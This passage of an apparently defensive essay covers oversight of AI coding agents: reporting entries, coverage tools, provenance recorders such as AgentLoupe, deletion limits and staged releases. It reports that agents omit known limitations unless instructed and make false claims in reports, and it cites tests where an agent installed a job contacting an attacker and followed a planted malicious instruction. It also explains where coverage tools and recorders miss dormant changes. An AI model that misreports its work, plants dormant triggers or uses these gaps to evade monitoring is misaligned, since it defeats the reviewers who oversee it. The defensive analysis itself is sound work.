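Agents seem to write such entries when instructed to but rarely do so otherwise. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave agents ten small programming tasks, with either an ordinary request or a detailed brief that specified what to report. None of the reports on ordinary requests mentioned known limitations, but 80% of those on detailed briefs did. No agent in these 60 runs wrote a section on remaining risks, but agents wrote one in all four further runs where the instructions required it. Runs with the detailed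 brief used 13% more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took 38% longer, or about 12 extra seconds.

All of these agents did the work correctly, so the experiment can't show whether a section on remaining risks would reveal a real dormant fault. An agent could satisfy the requirement for such a section with a vague sentence. An entry like "Not tried: file missing" is harder to fake because a reviewer can check it against the test records.

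### What coverage tools can flag

A coverage tool records which lines of a program run during its tests, so it can produce the second entry automatically. In both billing versions it would flag "return 0".

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how much of the code that agents change is run by projects' existing tests. They ran the test suites for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests, all written by agents and merged. The existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

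Of 44 Python refactorings in which agents also changed tests, only five had better coverage of the changed code as a result. Across all types of Python change, agents often added tests that ran code other than the code they had changed.

Tests also often miss the kinds of code where a dormant change is likely to be. They missed 71.4% of the new return statements in Python and 39.8% in Java. They missed 81.0% of the error-handling code in Python and 86.0% in Java, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. Error-handling code runs when a file is missing or a service doesn't respond, and ordinary tests seldom create those conditions.

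People's code may be no better tested than agents' code. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared pull requests with and without detectable agent involvement in the same Java projects. In the 95 projects they could build, they found no difference in how well tests covered changes to the main code.

With coverage this low, a full list of untested lines could include most of a Python change, and reviewers would soon stop reading it. The summary could start with the untested lines that follow a new condition and leave the rest in an attached file.

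Coverage tools also miss some changes. Suppose the agent had written the missing-file version as one line that looks up the limit and supplies 0 if it finds nothing. With the file present, the tests would run that line without ever using the 0, and the tool would count it as covered. A deleted line cannot appear in the list either, so the tool would not have flagged the change in which the IT manager disabled a security notification. To assess a deletion, the reviewer needs to know what the old line did.

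### Recording later effects and tracing them back

System-level recorders are better suited to tracking scheduled jobs. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*, the current release of AgentSight records the commands an agent runs, the files it writes or deletes and the servers it contacts. If an agent adds a job to the system's schedule file, the recorder can log that write. Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight slowed three typical agent tasks by 2.9% on average.

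For the billing change, however, AgentSight would log only two edited files and a test run. It also follows only the agent's process and that process's descendants. When a scheduled job starts hours later, the system's scheduler launches it, so AgentSight doesn't connect the job with the agent.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, designed a recorder that keeps this connection:

1. When the agent sends a new prompt to its language model, the recorder gives that exchange a number.
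2. The number passes to every process the agent starts in response.
3. When one of these processes writes a file, the recorder attaches the number to the file.
4. If another program later opens or runs the file, that program receives the number too.

In one test, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a connection to an attacker's machine. The system's scheduler ran the job after a delay, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. In another test, an agent left a malicious instruction in a file, an agent in a later session followed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. AgentLoupe slowed the agents by 4.5% to 8.0%, depending on the task.

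These are only two cases, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the recorder misses a link or adds a false one. They keep the numbers in the memory of a single machine's operating system, so if an agent commits code to a shared project and the company then installs it on another server, the code would presumably arrive without its number.

A company can bridge that gap with the project's history. If every deletion in the billing log included the version of the code that performed it, an engineer could find the commit that last changed the retention function and, with some agents, follow a link from the commit to the session. This would help because the invoices would disappear on the night of the settings migration, so the engineers would start by investigating the migration. The fault, however, is in the retention function. Reversing the migration might be the right emergency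 repair, but it would leave "return 0" in the code.

### Stopping the damage when the trigger holds

Testers have to guess the trigger before release, but a check at the time of the effect only has to detect that something harmful is about to happen. By then the trigger condition has been met, and the real data, accounts and settings are in place. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026), which describes work on more than 6,000 services, concludes that no amount of testing before release can replace a gradual release with monitoring. Uber's practice drills revealed problems that broad testing had missed, such as slower responses from drivers at certain airports.

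For the billing service, the simplest such check is a limit on bulk deletion. If invoices arrive at a steady rate, the service stores 2,555 days' worth and deletes one day's worth each night, or about 0.04% of the total. If deleting more than 1% required approval, the job could still catch up without approval after a three-week breakdown. The limit would stop both versions of the faulty change, because each would try to delete everything.

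The limit would miss smaller errors. If a change shortened the retention period by 20 days, the job would delete 21 days' worth on the first night, or about 0.8%. The limit also could not stop a fault that does a little harm at a time, such as the code that inserted stray letters into transmitted data. The limit must be in code that the agent cannot edit as part of the same task, or a later tidying job might remove it.

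Soft deletion, which hides data for a set period before erasing it, would give staff time to notice smaller losses. Google Cloud lists it among its standard safeguards, along with advance notice to the customer and human approval. UniSuper received no notice because the system sent one only when a customer had requested the deletion. A safeguard should apply to every large deletion, since nobody can list all the possible reasons for one in advance. UniSuper's backups survived and were a large part of the recovery.

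The service could also alert an engineer the first time a changed line that no test ran is executed in production. The coverage report already lists these lines. If the line affects deletions or payments, the service could wait for approval before continuing. In the billing service, this would stop the job when it reached "return 0", even months later.

At the coverage rates Dipongkor and colleagues found, most of these alerts would arrive soon after a release and be harmless. A line that first runs three months after the release deserves more attention. Somebody also has to read the alert and act on it, and at Knight Capital nobody acted on 97 emails.

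Such safeguards can work without preventing the fault. *FIRE* (2026) evaluates three safeguards for experiments connected to live systems, where bad inputs or hidden faults in other software can cause failures.

Faults still occurred once all three safeguards were active, but they no longer placed any recorded burden on computing resources. This compares an earlier period with a later one, so other improvements may have contributed.

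### When every server meets the trigger at once

In a staged release, a company gives new code to a small group of servers first and compares them with the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, and the company can withdraw it. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimated this method could prevent a quarter of its incidents.

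The comparison works only while some servers still run the old code, but a dormant change usually takes effect after the release has finished. A change triggered by a date then takes effect on every server at once. Google warns that both groups can change together, and recommends also checking fixed standards, such as a maximum error rate. In the billing service, a single nightly job handles the whole database, so a staged release would help only if the company split the job, for example by customer.

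Microsoft's cloud service failed in this way on 29 February 2012. *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* explains that each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year. The program calculated the end date by adding one to the year, which on that day gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. The certificate failed, so the virtual machine could not start properly.

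Microsoft had divided its servers into clusters of about 1,000 to contain faults, and was gradually releasing a new version. But the old version had the same error, so the condition that triggered it was met in every cluster at midnight UTC. After three failed starts, the management software classified the server as broken and moved its virtual machines to other servers, where they failed again.

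A limit on how many servers the software could mark as broken stopped this spread, although nobody had designed the limit with leap years in mind. In the clusters that were being updated, it took effect after 75 minutes, halted automatic repairs and updates, and alerted staff, who found the error less than an hour and a half later.

The repair caused a second outage. Engineers tested a corrected package on one server without checking its network connection, then installed it on all servers in seven clusters at once. The package contained an incompatible component and disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including those that had been healthy. An emergency fix needs a staged release too, even when the original fault bypassed the stages.

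The leap-day error also shows a gap in the five summary entries. The faulty line had no condition or default, and it ran whenever a new virtual machine started, so a coverage tool would have counted it as tested. The entry on conditions should therefore include every new use of the clock, even where no "if" follows.

A company could keep a small isolated copy of the service running with its clock set a week ahead, so that a date trigger would usually take effect there first. Unlike a single test before release, the copy would also include every later change to the code. If the change instead depends on a file being missing, the company can stage the migration by removing the old file from one copy of the service before the others.

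### Conditional code is everywhere

One objection to recording conditional effects is that ordinary software is full of dormant conditions. Feature flags stay off until somebody turns them on, licences expire, and programs renew certificates shortly before the old ones run out. Dipongkor and colleagues counted 3,094 new "if" lines that agents had added in Python, and tests had missed 62.5% of them. A reviewer would not have time to treat every condition as a possible logic bomb.

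The company can match many of these conditions with something it already knows. A new flag should appear in its list of flags, and a licence date should match a contract. The year 2027 in the billing function matches nothing, and a request to tidy the service doesn't explain it. Even legitimate conditions belong in the record because they can do harm. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* reports a worldwide storage outage that began when somebody failed to replace a certificate in time.

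The objection is strongest when harmful changes are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 changes, of which one is harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones:

```
harmful changes flagged:       1 × 0.90 = 0.9 on average
innocent changes flagged:  9,999 × 0.02 = about 200

chance that a flagged change is harmful:
    0.9 / (0.9 + 200) = about 0.45%, or 1 in 223
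```

A better detection rate would barely help, because even a perfect one would raise the 0.9 only to 1. To make half of the alarms genuine, the company would need to cut false alarms to about one in 11,000 innocent changes. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* likewise concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of software that detects break-ins. At the rate of 17% or more that Samhi and Bartel found for their version of TriggerScope, the company would have at least 1,700 false alarms.

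The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since the true proportion of harmful changes is unknown. But agents now produce enough code for the totals to matter. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests. The same detector would flag nearly 19,000 of them, of which about 84 would be harmful.

Checking the alarms may still be worthwhile. At 15 minutes each, 200 false alarms take 50 hours of a reviewer's time, which costs far less than the more than $10 million in damage at Omega Engineering. But checking only helps if the reviewer recognises the harmful change when it comes, and many reviewers would miss it after a hundred harmless alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for break-in alarms, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

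A second check can remove most false alarms before a person sees them. If it also catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's, four innocent changes and 0.81 harmful ones remain on average. But two checks that both read the code would probably make some of the same errors. A better second check would run each flagged change on a copy of the data, with its condition met, and forward only those that do something the request doesn't explain.

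Meta's experience suggests that steady work can greatly reduce false alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks that compare updated servers with others during a release and can reverse the update. In one year, the company cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers try a proposed check on 30 days of past data. This rate isn't comparable with the 2% above. It appears to be the share of alarms that were false, since engineers verified it by examining 500 failed checks. The share can be this low because faulty releases are much more common than sabotage.

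### Which alarms to read first, and who should pay

A reviewer with 200 alarms should start with those that could do the most damage. The likelihood that a change is harmful is hard to estimate, but a tool can often determine what the changed value controls. Conditions that affect deletion, payments, passwords or access for many users should come first, especially if nobody could undo the effect, while one that affects a button's colour can wait. If a tenth of the innocent changes affected something serious, the reviewer would have about 20 to read first, and the billing change would be among them.

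Similarly, KL and colleagues at Meta are extending their checks to report how badly a measurement has failed and on how many servers, so that the response can be proportionate. Their system also identifies the critical dependencies of the service being updated and runs those services' checks. Ranking by damage likewise requires information about how the parts of a system are connected. The ranking can still be wrong. Before July 2024, for example, few people would have ranked a mismatch between 20 and 21 fields near the top.

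Much of the burden now falls on whoever receives the agent's work. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a false claim in a report, resolving it took, on average, 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Many recipients have little time for this. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which the median pull request, whether by an agent or a person, had no review comments on its code.

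The person or company that runs the agent should pay for the five entries and for running the flagged conditions. They chose to use the agent, they gain from its speed, and Schmalbach's results suggest that the extra reporting costs little. An open-source maintainer, who may be a volunteer, could reasonably decline to review an agent's pull request that lacks the entries. Even with the entries, the maintainer would still need to read the pull request, because the sender could have filled them in carelessly or dishonestly.

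The people responsible for the data should set limits on deletion, since they know how much is deleted on a normal night, but they may never do so. KL and colleagues found that most teams at Meta never changed their default checks, and that improving those defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks. A company could therefore give every service that deletes records a default limit and require teams to ask before raising it.
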